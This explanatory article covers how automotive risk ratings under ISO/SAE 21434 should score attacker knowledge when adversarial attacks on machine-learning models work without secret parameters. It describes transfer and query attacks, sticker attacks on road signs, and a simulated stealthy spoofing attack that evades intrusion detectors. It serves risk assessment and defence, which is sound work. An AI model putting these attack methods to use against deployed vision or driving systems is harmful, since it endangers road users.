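# Rating attacker knowledge when attacks on machine-learning models work without it

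## How feasibility schemes score what an attacker must know

An attack feasibility rating is a grade for how easily someone could carry out a particular attack on a product. Security engineers use these ratings to decide which weaknesses in cars, smartcards and similar products need treatment. They often calculate a rating by adding up points for the time, skill, equipment, access to the product and unpublished design information that the attack would require. More points mean a harder attack and a lower rating.

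Points for information are hard to assign when the product contains a machine-learning model, such as the image-recognition model behind a car's camera. Under the scoring rules, a maker can earn points by keeping the model's inner workings secret, yet researchers have misled models whose inner workings they had never seen. People dispute whether the secrecy deserves those points, and the answer depends on the details of the scoring.

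### Risk assessment in ISO/SAE 21434

In the car industry, the framework for this work is the standard *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), which engineers call ISO/SAE 21434. It covers the electrical and electronic systems of series production vehicles, including their components and interfaces. Breier and Hou note in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) that UN Regulation No. 155 makes a vehicle-level risk assessment a condition of type approval, the official clearance that a new type of vehicle needs.

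The procedure is called threat analysis and risk assessment, or TARA. The standard illustrates it with a headlamp system, and *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) works through that example. The engineers first define the item, which is the component or set of components that performs a vehicle function. Here, the item switches the headlamps on and off at the driver's request and dips them for oncoming traffic. The engineers then list its assets, the things of value in it, and ask what would happen if one lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. One asset is the signal that requests the lamps. If someone falsifies that signal, the lamps may go out while the car is travelling at night, and it may hit a tree. ISO/SAE call this kind of consequence a damage scenario. A threat scenario is the potential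 cause, in this case the spoofing of the lamp signal.

An attack path is the set of deliberate actions that brings the threat scenario about. In the headlamp example the attacker breaks into the navigation unit over Bluetooth, the compromised unit transmits malicious control signals, the gateway between the car's internal networks forwards them, and the false "off" request reaches the switch. Engineers give each attack path a feasibility rating of high, medium, low or very low. They give each damage scenario an impact rating of severe, major, moderate or negligible, judging it separately for safety, money, operation of the vehicle and privacy. The two ratings together yield a risk value from 1 to 5. The standard's example matrix is this:

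| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Bluetooth attack has medium feasibility and severe impact, so its risk value is 4. A second attack in the same example floods the network with messages and leaves the headlamps stuck in low beam. It has low feasibility and moderate impact, so its risk value is 2. The team uses the risk value to decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. When impact is severe or major, each change of feasibility grade moves the risk value by one, so an error in the feasibility rating changes the value the team uses for that decision.

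### The point table

ISO/SAE 21434 does not prescribe a method for rating feasibility, but an annex gives three example approaches. The crudest is based only on the route of the attack. Attacks over a network rate high, those from an adjacent network medium, those that need local access low, and those that need physical access very low. Another uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a general scale for security flaws, and multiplies numbers for the route, the complexity of the attack, the privileges it needs and the involvement of a user. Neither of these two approaches scores knowledge of the product's design separately.

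The remaining approach does. It measures attack potential, the effort that an attack demands, by adding points for five factors. Breier and Hou reproduce the example values:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day: 0; up to 1 week: 1; up to 1 month: 4; up to 6 months: 17; more than 6 months: 19 |
| Specialist expertise | layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; multiple experts: 8 |
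| Knowledge of the item or component | public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; multiple bespoke: 9 |

| Sum of points | Attack feasibility rating |
|---|---|
| 0–13 | High |
| 14–19 | Medium |
| 20–24 | Low |
| 25 or more | Very low |

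Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. Expertise means general skill in a field, such as cryptography or chip design, while the knowledge factor concerns the particular product under attack. The window of opportunity reflects how much access to the target the attacker needs and how hard that access is to get. DefenseWeaver, an automated tool described in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025), also scores every attack method on these same five factors.

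A conventional hardware attack illustrates the scoring. Many chips release their stored software only after an authorisation check. An attacker can bypass the check by briefly disturbing the supply voltage at the right moment, which makes the processor skip an instruction. Breier and Hou score this "voltage glitch" for the first person to work it out on a chip without specific countermeasures. The attack takes up to a month (4 points), an expert (6) and specialised equipment (4). Access is unlimited (0) because the attacker can experiment on a donor unit, a product of the same type bought for private study. Knowledge also scores 0 because outsiders carried out the published attacks of this kind without confidential information. The total is 14, the lowest score in the medium band.

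If the same attack required restricted design documents, the sum would be 17 and the rating would still be medium. With confidential documents the sum would be 21 and the rating low, and with strictly confidential ones the sum would be 25 and the rating very low. For a severe impact, the risk value would therefore fall from 4 to 3 to 2 as the classification rose, with no change in the skill, time, access or tools required.

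The knowledge factor does not always carry that much weight. Because the high band is 14 points wide, an attack that scores 2 points or fewer on the other four factors keeps its high rating even if it needs strictly confidential information. The medium and low bands are only 6 and 5 points wide, so one knowledge level can decide the grade for attacks of moderate difficulty. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess, 2020), published before the final standard, gave a high rating to a three-step attack path. The first step needed public information and the other two needed restricted information. The most demanding steps called for an expert, the equipment was standard, access was unlimited, and the steps took 14, 7 and 1 days. On the 2021 table, an expert (6), a total of 22 days (4) and restricted information (3) add up to 13, the top of the high band. If the maker had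 classified the restricted information as confidential, the path would have scored 17 and dropped to medium.

Often several attack paths lead to the same harm. The standard's example for this case is to give the threat scenario the highest feasibility rating among its paths, a rule that Abouelnaga and Jakobs also describe in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023). Breier and Hou write it as

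φ(t) = max φ(P), taken over all paths P that realize the threat scenario t,

where φ is the feasibility rating. The reasoning is that attackers may choose their route and can be expected to take the easiest. Consider a secret key inside a control unit. An attacker might recover it by measuring the chip's power consumption while it encrypts, which Breier and Hou score at 14 points for a first attacker, or medium. If the maker has left a debugging port open, the attacker can read the key out for 4 points, and the threat scenario rates high whatever the first route would have cost.

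Under the highest-path rule, guarding a document well may make one attack path harder, but the overall rating stays the same as long as another path that doesn't need the document is as easy as the first one was.

### Where the knowledge factor comes from

The car industry took the attack-potential approach from the Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of information technology products. Its evaluation manual is the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (CEM, 2022), also published as ISO/IEC 18045. Evaluators use the sum of the points to judge whether a product withstands an attacker of a given strength. The bands are basic (0–9 points), enhanced-basic (10–13), moderate (14–19), high (20–24) and beyond high (25 or more). ISO/SAE 21434 has the same cut-offs at 14, 20 and 25, but it merges the two lowest bands and reverses the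 labels, so a low attack potential becomes a high feasibility.

Both tables score knowledge at 0, 3, 7 or 11 points. According to Abouelnaga and Jakobs, EVITA, an earlier European project on vehicle security, used the same values for knowledge but gave 10 points instead of 17 for an attack lasting up to six months. The agreement on knowledge reflects the schemes' common origin and is not evidence that the values were measured. The CEM states that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting to the technology and its environment.

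The two scales differ only in the names of their two upper levels. "Sensitive" and "critical" in the Common Criteria score the same points as "confidential" and "strictly confidential" in the car standard. The fullest definitions come from the smartcard industry, in ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), guidance that the European Union's cybersecurity agency published as a non-binding draft. The table below combines its definitions with those of the CEM.

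| ISO/SAE 21434 | Common Criteria | Points | Who holds the information | How the holder protects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Public | 0 | Anyone, for example through the internet, or any customer of the developer | No protection |
| Restricted | Restricted | 3 | The developer and partner organisations | Control within the developer's organisation; non-disclosure agreements with partners |
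| Confidential | Sensitive | 7 | Particular teams inside the developer's organisation | Access for team members only, on secure IT systems; strict need-to-know and a specific contract for any outsider |
| Strictly confidential | Critical | 11 | A few individuals | Very tight access control, strict need-to-know and an individual undertaking; for smartcards also secured premises with attack detection |

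Smartcard evaluators use their own point scale, which scores working out an attack for the first time separately from repeating it later. The scale also adds a level above critical for information that only a few individuals know and that the developer should keep on its premises.

ENISA's guidance classifies information by how well it is protected, so a label on a document is not enough to determine its class. For the upper levels, ENISA calls for a site audit to establish that the security measures are sufficient. Points depend on the class because a higher classification makes it harder for an attacker to obtain the information that the attack requires.

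To score the knowledge factor, a rater has to decide what the attacker needs to know, and then how well the owner guards it. An audit can establish only the second. If an attack needs several kinds of information, the most closely guarded kind sets the score. An attack that needs none scores 0, because ENISA's definition of the public level explicitly includes "no information". The Common Criteria methodology also lets evaluators choose values between the levels. For instance, if a developer has altered a publicly available design, the score may fall between 0 and 3, depending on how much the alterations matter to the attack.

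### Why design knowledge mattered for chips and software

For the products that the Common Criteria was developed around, the two judgements usually agreed, because the documents a developer guarded were often the ones an attacker wanted. Software may contain leftover test code, undocumented interfaces or back doors that user manuals don't mention. Someone with the source code can find them by reading it, while an outsider has to find them by chance or reverse-engineer the program. According to the CEM, developers of some products closely control the implementation because its details would help an attacker. Evaluators likewise search public sources for known weaknesses at the lowest levels of vulnerability analysis, and systematically examine the developer's design evidence at the higher levels.

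Attacks on chips can depend even more on what the attacker knows. An attacker who wants to disturb a computation must find the right place on the chip and the right instant, and may have to reverse-engineer hardware or software to do so. Design data would shorten the search, but it is hard to steal and even harder to use. ENISA points out that modern chip design involves huge databases and sophisticated purpose-built tools, so extracting anything useful takes enough effort to make detection likely, even with an insider's help.

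An attacker without the documents may still succeed. The CEM notes that the factors can substitute for one another, as when expertise saves time, and a patient expert may work out what the documents would have revealed. But this takes more time or better equipment. Giving points for secrecy makes sense under these conditions because the attacker must either obtain the secret or do something about as difficult.

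Some attacks in conventional security also require no knowledge of the design, and the CEM uses one as its worked example. A terminal protects user accounts with a number of four to six digits, with no repeated digits or simple sequences. In the worst case the user picks four digits, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, less 14 forbidden sequences, or 5,026. The terminal locks after repeated failures, which limits the attacker to 60 guesses an hour. Finding the right number takes 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours. The attacker is a layman with standard equipment and no knowledge of the design, and the methodology scores the whole attack at 1 point. Keeping the design documents secret would not change that score, since the attacker learns everything necessary from the terminal's replies.

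### Attacks on machine-learning models

Many attacks on machine-learning models resemble the guessing attack in this way. The standard vocabulary for them comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model get it wrong, though people often still see it correctly or notice no change. The change can be digital, such as a faint pattern over an image, or physical, such as black and white stickers that make a model misclassify a road sign. The target model is the one the attacker wants to mislead. In one early formulation, the attacker solves an optimisation problem to find the smallest change δ to an input x that makes the model's answer f(x + δ) equal to a wrong answer t of their choice.

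The attacker's knowledge determines how directly that problem can be solved. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's parameters, which are the numbers set by training. In the NIST taxonomy, the attacker also has full knowledge of the rest of the system, including its training data and architecture. The attacker can then calculate how each small change to the input would shift the model's answer, and use the results to choose changes that lead to a wrong one. Researchers study this case mainly to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the parameters and knows little or nothing else about the system, but can often submit inputs and see the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, since they use only the interfaces that ordinary users have. Gray-box attacks lie in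 between. For example, the attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters, or may have data of the same kind as the training data.

Black-box attackers have two main ways to make up for lacking the model's parameters. In a transfer attack, the attacker uses white-box methods to make adversarial examples for a surrogate model, a substitute that the attacker fully controls, and then tries them on the target, hoping that both models make the same mistakes. In a query attack, the attacker sends inputs to the target, observes the outputs and adjusts the next input accordingly. Some query attacks need the model's confidence scores, while others need only its final answer. Attackers can also combine the two methods by training the surrogate on answers from the target.

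"White-box" and "black-box" don't correspond to levels in the point table, because they describe what an attacker knows, while "restricted" and "confidential" describe how an owner protects information. A carmaker may meet every condition for the strictly confidential level by keeping the parameters of its sign-recognition model on a secured system open to a few named employees. A white-box attacker would have to get past that protection, so the 11 points would reflect a real obstacle. But an attacker may never need the protected file if they train a surrogate on public images of road signs, or show signs to a purchased car and record its reactions.

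If the rater scores both attackers by the class of the file, the second also receives 11 points, for a secret that the attack does not need. Those points can lower the model's feasibility rating. The same number of points separated medium from very low in the voltage-glitch sum, and for a severe impact they can reduce the risk value from 4 to 2. The highest-path rule cannot correct the mistake, because it compares ratings that already include the undeserved points.

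## The case for rating every model as publicly known

The simplest way to keep undeserved points out of a rating is to score the knowledge factor at 0 for every machine-learning model, however closely the maker guards it. The score would rise only if the maker proved that an attacker needs the information it keeps secret. This default comes from military cryptography.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

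In an 1883 study of military ciphers, Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a good cipher, the second being that the system must not require secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) states the modern version, that the security of a cryptosystem must lie only in the choice of its keys and everything else should count as public knowledge. A key is a small secret, such as a word or number, that the correspondents agree on.

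Kerckhoffs had a practical reason. The French army used a code dictionary, which is useless unless many people have a copy. He argued that even if all of them were loyal, any battle one of them fought in could give the secret away. An army also cannot replace its whole system at short notice, so his third requirement was that correspondents be able to change the key at will. Gantmann and Akhawe write in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people often forget this requirement.

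The mathematician Claude Shannon also assumed, in his 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, that the enemy knows which system is in use. He conceded that this is often untrue, but called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since one must expect any system to be found out eventually. He added that doubt about the type of cipher can be treated as part of the key. By this measure, an attacker who knows that the model in a car has one of eight common architectures lacks only three bits of information about which one it is.

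Kerckhoffs's reasoning fits cars well, because every car sold contains a copy of the model. Saltzer and Schroeder considered it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret in their 1975 design principles (quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog, 2005).

### From ciphers to models

Researchers who test machine-learning models adopted the principle almost unchanged. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises anyone evaluating a defence against adversarial examples to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. It considers it unreasonable to expect the algorithm to stay secret, even when the attacker has only black-box access. It also points out that a model that withstands white-box attackers will withstand black-box ones, but that the reverse does not follow.

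This advice came from experience with failed defences. Many attacks use the model's gradients, which measure how its answer shifts with small changes to the input. Some defences distort the gradients so that these attacks fail. Inputs that fool the model still exist, though, and an attacker who knows about the distortion can find them by querying the model or by optimising a different quantity. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) demonstrates attacks on seven defences. It recommends that any compelling test at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and query the model. That minimum leaves out the parameters, so it does not treat everything as public.

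White-box testing has become the most common scenario in robustness research because it allows the strongest attacks, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) cites Kerckhoffs's principle as a reason to assume that attackers know the details of the detector under test.

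Cryptography still permits one secret, the key, and a carmaker might argue that its model's parameters are its key. Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for a permissible secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to learn anything about it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers drawn each time the model runs can meet both conditions. A fixed random number added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

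Model parameters fail the first condition. A cryptographer can generate a new key instantly, but a carmaker would have to train a new model, check that it still drives safely and install it in every car. The parameters may also fail the second condition, since every answer the model gives depends on them and may reveal something about them.

These arguments support designing and testing models as if attackers knew them, but they do not establish that secrecy deserves no points in a feasibility rating. A robustness test checks whether a misleading input exists, whereas a feasibility rating measures how much effort it takes to find and use one. Carlini and colleagues themselves say that an evaluation should depend on its purpose, and that testing a spam filter against outsiders calls for a different evaluation from studying the worst case for a self-driving car. *The Pitfalls of "Security by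 Obscurity"* (2025) adds that Kerckhoffs warned against secrecy as the main protection, which still allows secrecy as one measure among many.

Even a mathematical proof in favour of openness leaves this gap. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, observe that the security community had distrusted secrecy on the basis of experience, without theoretical or empirical foundations. They model hackers who choose which system to examine. Some would report a flaw and others would exploit it, and the exploiters usually have more to gain. Closed systems cost more to examine, so they attract mainly hackers who expect a large reward. If there are enough hackers, and at least some honest ones can examine open systems at no cost, an exploiter is more likely to be the first to find the flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

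The proof assumes that secrecy makes a system harder to examine, and the knowledge factor is meant to measure exactly that difficulty, so a rater could accept the result and still award the points. The benefit of openness also depends on whether the maker can fix the flaws that honest hackers report, and Carlini and colleagues found that most proposed defences against adversarial examples soon fail.

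### Breier and Hou's rating rules

To get from a design principle to a score, one needs a rule about who must prove what. Breier and Hou proposed such rules in October 2026 for hardware attacks on vehicles. They did not write them for attacks on machine-learning models. Their starting point is that a feasibility rating is itself a claim about resistance. A team that rates a hardware attack very low claims that the chip resists it strongly, whether or not anyone has checked. They set four rules:

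1. Rate the attack for a follower, someone who reproduces a known attack, unless evidence shows that the groundwork has to be repeated on each unit. Vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, which gives methods time to spread.
2. Set the window of opportunity for the attacker with the widest access among those who could cause the damage. If all units share the same asset, that attacker has a donor unit and unlimited time.
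3. Give no credit for the resistance of a particular implementation until the required evidence exists. If nobody has published a matching attack, use reference values for a follower in the meantime.
4. Once the evidence exists, set each factor to the level that it supports and refer to it in the rating.

They add that "obscurity is not rated as resistance". Knowledge counts as public unless evidence shows that the attacker needs information that the maker controls and nobody can recover from a donor unit.

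The evidence required depends on the stakes. A supplier's summary of an evaluation is enough in some cases, but the team needs test results it can review if the impact is major or severe and the attack either extends beyond one unit or defeats a check that other protections rely on. A description of the countermeasures does not count in either case, because it does not show how strong they are.

The rules can change a rating substantially. Breier and Hou consider an attacker who uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a control unit's startup software check. The first person to work out the attack needs up to six months, and the attack scores 27 points, which means very low feasibility. Someone who repeats it with a donor unit needs up to a week, and the score falls to 11, which means high feasibility. In another example, the attacker measures a security chip's power consumption to recover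 its keys. This attack scores 27 and has a risk value of 2 if the supplier provides a suitable evaluation summary, but scores 8 and has a risk value of 5 otherwise.

Breier and Hou also define when one attack path makes another irrelevant. Let v(P) be the list of the five factor levels that a path P requires, and let C(P) be the set of damage scenarios that it can cause. A path P′ dominates P if

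C(P′) ⊇ C(P) and v(P′) ≤ v(P) in every component.

P′ can do all the harm that P can, and it requires no more time, expertise, knowledge, access or equipment. The comparison uses only the order of the levels, so a team can make it before assigning any points. Because P′ is at least as feasible, P cannot raise the risk under the highest-path rule while P′ remains.

Dominance is remediable if a control in the product can remove the easier path or make it hard enough, and inherent otherwise. For the secret key described earlier, the open debugging port dominates the power measurement, so the team closes the port first and then reassesses the measurement. As an example of inherent dominance, an attacker might disturb a control unit's hardware merely to make it reset. The same attacker could silence the unit by flooding its network with messages, which the network's design allows.

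### Applying the rules to models

The follower rule suits models in one respect, because cars with the same software run the same model, and a sticker pattern that misleads one car may well mislead the others. But a follower who has only a published method must still apply it to the new target, and a software update may stop an existing pattern from working. Hardware attackers who use electromagnetic pulses similarly have to search again for the right position and timing on each new target. A rater should therefore ask whether the follower has a finished pattern or only instructions for making one.

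The rule about access covers only the preparation for an attack on a camera model. The attacker can prepare on a purchased car for as long as they like, but must then place the altered sign where a victim will drive past. Breier and Hou's attacker profiles describe access to a vehicle's hardware or software, but not to the roadside. The two also say that sensor spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) needs its own interpretation. If a rater applied the purchased car's unlimited window of opportunity to the whole attack path, the score would leave out the work of placing the sign.

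Withholding credit until there is evidence makes as much sense for a model as for a chip, but the reference values for chips do not apply to models. Breier and Hou derived those values from published hardware attacks, and someone would have to derive new ones from attacks on models. That may be difficult. Breier and Hou cite earlier work on models for automated driving by Schröder and Breier, who concluded that an attacker's effort cannot be expressed as a single value.

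The evidence would have to meet a demanding standard. Carlini and colleagues give little weight to tests that run existing attacks with their default settings. Testers have to design attacks against the particular defence, and even then they can only report that they failed to break it. A carmaker's statement that it trained the model to resist adversarial examples would resemble the chip supplier's description of countermeasures and earn no points.

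The rule on obscurity carries over most directly because it concerns information, not the physics of chips. The rating starts at zero, and to raise it the maker would have to show both that the attack fails without the secret parameters and that nobody can read those parameters out of a purchased car.

Dominance also carries over, because its definition doesn't mention hardware. Someone who can put stickers on a stop sign can also cover the sign, which takes no knowledge of any model. If the harm is a car driving through the junction, and the car relies on its camera alone to know it must stop, covering the sign dominates the sticker attack. It does not dominate a sticker attack that makes the car read a higher speed limit, because a covered sign cannot cause that harm.

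An attack built on a surrogate model dominates one that uses stolen parameters only if it causes the same harm and needs no more time, skill, access or equipment. If training the surrogate takes longer, neither attack dominates and the team has to score both.

### The cost of a wrong rating

An economic argument also supports the default. When a team prepares a safety case (the documented argument that a product is acceptably safe), wrongly rating an attack as infeasible may leave people exposed for as long as the cars are on the road, while wrongly rating it as feasible means paying for an unnecessary test or defence.

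Let q be the probability that attackers can succeed without the secret, L the expected loss in that case if the team does nothing, and D the cost of a defence that would prevent the loss. The defence is worthwhile when qL > D. If L is a hundred times D, the team should defend even if it is almost 99% sure that attackers need the secret.

ud din and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems*, provide an example of how far a rating can be off. In their simulation, an attacker on a car's internal network falsifies the measured distance from the centre of the lane, and the lane-keeping system steers the car off course. They compared an attacker who has the confidential design data with one who only records normal network traffic and fits a statistical model to it.

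| | With design data | With recorded traffic only |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 7 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Sum and feasibility | 21, low | 8, high |
| Risk value (severe impact) | 3 | 5 |
| Greatest departure from course | 1.25 m | 1.25 m |
| Time outside the lane | 9.20 s | 9.21 s |

The second attacker did just as much damage while knowing nothing about the five machine-learning intrusion detectors. They raised alarms on at most 2.4% of samples, compared with 1% in normal traffic. A team that considered only the attacker with design data would have recorded a risk value of 3 instead of the correct 5. The two attackers' ratings differ by 13 points, of which 7 come from the knowledge factor and 6 from time and expertise.

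The simulated vehicle weighed 380 kg and travelled at 20 km/h, and both attackers could already read and alter network messages. The result is therefore weak evidence about altered road signs, but it is good evidence that a rater can overestimate what an attacker needs by starting from the data a designer would use.

The economic argument assumes that a working defence exists, which is often untrue for adversarial examples. L also depends on whether anyone will attempt the attack, and Carlini and colleagues remark that real adversaries may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars. No one has measured how often the strict rules require too much. Breier and Hou checked their rules against ten published attacks, all successful, so the test could reveal dangerous attacks that the rules miss but not harmless ones that they flag.

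### If most attacks rate high

The main objection to the default is that most ratings may end up "high" if every attack on a model scores 0 for knowledge. The team could not then use the ratings to decide which attacks to defend against first.

Ratings in published examples do cluster near the top of the scale. In Breier and Hou's worked example of a gateway control unit, every hardware path scored without evidence of resistance gets between 3 and 11 points and rates high, with a risk value of 4 or 5. Of the seven attacks that ud din and Ahmed assessed, six rated as highly feasible, and five of those six had the maximum risk value of 5.

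Defenders of the default can answer that the other four factors and the impact still distinguish the cases, and impact does to some extent. When feasibility is high, the risk value is 1, 3, 4 or 5 for negligible, moderate, major or severe impact, so a model that recognises speech commands for the radio will rank below one that recognises pedestrians. But several models that each help the car avoid hitting people may all have severe impact and a risk value of 5. Breier and Hou say that organisations commonly reduce any risk of 3 or more. Every attack with high feasibility and at least moderate impact reaches that threshold.

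The other four factors help less than the answer suggests. An attack that takes an expert (6 points) a month (4) and has a moderate window of opportunity (4) scores 14, which is enough for a medium rating. But the follower rule may replace the expert with a proficient person (3) who needs a week (1), and the access rule may reduce the window to 0. With standard equipment, that leaves 4 points. Adding 7 for confidential knowledge would bring the total to 11, and the rating would still be high. Only strictly confidential knowledge, worth 11 points, would change it to medium. For attacks this easy, the bunching comes mainly from the rules about followers and access.

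The high band is so wide that it hides further differences. Of the five attacks that ud din and Ahmed gave a risk value of 5, three scored 1 point and two scored 8. Sorting by points would separate the two groups but would wrongly put the 1-point attacks first, because the monitors easily detected all three. ud din and Ahmed propose multiplying the product of impact and feasibility by the share of attacked samples that the best monitor misses. The stealthy attack then has a risk value of 4.91, while the other four fall to between 1.00 and 2.35. This adjustment is not part of ISO/SAE 21434, but it ranks the attacks by how often they go undetected, which affects the danger to the driver.

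The objection therefore holds for safety-critical models, because rating them all as publicly known often leaves a team with a long list of equal ratings. Adding points for secrecy would be a poor remedy if the attacks work without the secret, since it would rank models by how well the maker guards its files. A team can set better priorities by dealing with dominating paths first and then testing the models whose failure would do the most harm.

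## The case for giving points to a well-kept secret

The strongest objection to rating every model as publicly known is that secrecy can be a security control like any other, with rules, inspections and consequences for failure. Smartcard evaluators treat it this way. They give points for secrecy, but for the higher classes they require an audit of how well the maker keeps the secret. If an attack does require closely guarded information, a rater who ignores that protection will overstate how feasible the attack is.

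### Secrecy as an audited control

ENISA's smartcard guidance was a non-binding draft when it appeared in February 2025. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) added this version to the list of applicable documents for the European Common Criteria scheme (EUCC), under which makers can voluntarily have their products certified (ENISA, *EUCC Certification Scheme*). Evaluators must use it for smartcard certifications that began on or after 29 December 2025.

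ENISA's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023) sets out what auditors look for. The developer must sort its documents, data and materials into the classes that evaluators use for the knowledge factor. Critical information may require two authorised people to be present at all times. The developer should also vet its staff, search its logs for breaches and keep a full record of the parts it destroys. The Commission's regulation replaced this edition with a second version.

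The audit covers every organisation that helps develop or produce the product, including subcontractors. An equivalent audit for a camera model would include any supplier that helped train it.

The duty continues after certification. If a developer changes its confidentiality controls in a way that could affect secure development or production, the European Commission treats this as a major change that requires re-evaluation. New threats can also lead to a reassessment, and the certification body should withdraw the certificate if the product fails it.

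Even with these audits, smartcard evaluators give secrecy less weight than the car industry's example table does. A smartcard needs 31 points to count as resistant to attackers with high attack potential, according to GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a set of slides from an industry body for secure chips. The comparable threshold in ISO/SAE 21434 is 25 points, at which the feasibility of an attack is rated very low.

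| Class in the car standard (smartcard name) | Smartcard points for working out the attack | Share of 31 | Car points | Share of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 2 | 6% | 3 | 12% |
| Confidential (sensitive) | 4 | 13% | 7 | 28% |
| Strictly confidential (critical) | 6 | 19% | 11 | 44% |

Smartcard evaluators add the points for working out an attack to the points for repeating it. Information needed to work out the attack adds no points for the repeat, because ENISA assumes that a written procedure gives the follower whatever they need. ENISA concedes that this is a worst case, since rival criminal groups may not share their methods. The total still counts the secrets that the first attacker needed, whereas Breier and Hou's rule for followers usually leaves them out.

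ENISA also has a rule for substitutes for an "open sample", a special unit on which evaluators can run their own test software or bypass some protections. An attack that needs an open sample earns up to 9 extra points, depending on how closely the developer guards the samples. If a "sibling product" already on sale offers the same feature, the evaluator must take its availability into account. If anyone can buy the sibling but it is not publicly known that it can replace the sample, the evaluator awards 2 points for the effort of finding and using it.

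A surrogate model resembles a sibling product, so by the same reasoning, a carmaker that guards its own model perfectly would earn few points if an attacker could do just as well with a model from the internet.

### Hiding whether a model is defended

The most direct evidence that secrecy can help protect machine-learning models comes from Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum's *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026). They studied one secret: whether the owner of an image-recognition model has defended it against adversarial examples, for instance by training it on altered images.

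The researchers ran nine transfer attacks on 181 models, 92 undefended and 89 defended. Eighteen models served as surrogates and the other 163 as targets. Some of the models sort tiny images into the 10 classes of the CIFAR-10 dataset, and the others sort larger photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The attacks could change each colour value of a pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet. An attack counted as a success if the target gave any wrong answer.

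The table shows the share of images that the targets misclassified, averaged over the nine attacks. The figures in brackets are the percentage-point increases over the error rate without an attack.

| Target | Surrogate | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Undefended | 77.4% (+71.4) | 57.4% (+33.2) |
| Undefended | Defended | 25.3% (+19.3) | 31.3% (+7.1) |
| Defended | Undefended | 14.8% (+2.5) | 30.0% (+1.7) |
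| Defended | Defended | 20.4% (+8.1) | 32.3% (+4.0) |

On average, the attacks added less than half as many errors when the surrogate did not match the target. This was true for both kinds of target and on both datasets. An owner who hides the defence may therefore lead attackers to prepare on the wrong kind of surrogate.

However, attackers can guess whether a model has a defence, and many will expect an important model to have one. Fenaux and colleagues analysed this guessing as a zero-sum game, in which the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. The attacker chooses a defended or undefended surrogate, and the defender chooses a defended or undefended target. The researchers measured the value of the secret as the difference between the attacker's result when neither side knows the other's choice and its result when the defender announces its choice beforehand.

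For VNI-FGSM, one of the strongest attacks, the error rates on ImageNet were:

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who must announce their choice should defend the model. The attacker then uses a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41%. A defender who can keep the choice secret does slightly better by occasionally leaving the model undefended, because an attacker who expects a defence then achieves an error rate of only 34.84%. If the defender leaves the model undefended too often, the attacker will switch to an undefended surrogate and may raise the error rate to 58.16%.

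Let p be the probability that the target is undefended. The defender's best choice of p makes both surrogates equally useful to the attacker:

58.16p + 30.01(1 − p) = 34.84p + 36.41(1 − p)

The solution is p ≈ 0.215, which gives an error rate of 36.07% whichever surrogate the attacker uses. Secrecy lowers the defender's error rate by 0.34 percentage points.

On CIFAR-10, secrecy has no value against the same attack. A defended target makes fewer errors whichever surrogate the attacker picks, so the attacker can predict that the defender will use one. Across the nine attacks and two datasets, secrecy helped in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also pick the best of the nine attacks, secrecy helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10.

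### How far the result goes

These gains are small compared with the effect of the defence itself. In the ImageNet example, openly defending the model cuts the error rate by 21.75 points, and secrecy cuts it by another 0.34 points.

Even that benefit requires the defender to leave the model undefended about a fifth of the time. A carmaker that always defends its models gains nothing by hiding this from an attacker who assumes it anyway. The defender could also publish p without helping the attacker, since both surrogates would still give 36.07%. Only the outcome of the random choice has to stay secret, so that outcome is more like a cryptographic key than a confidential design.

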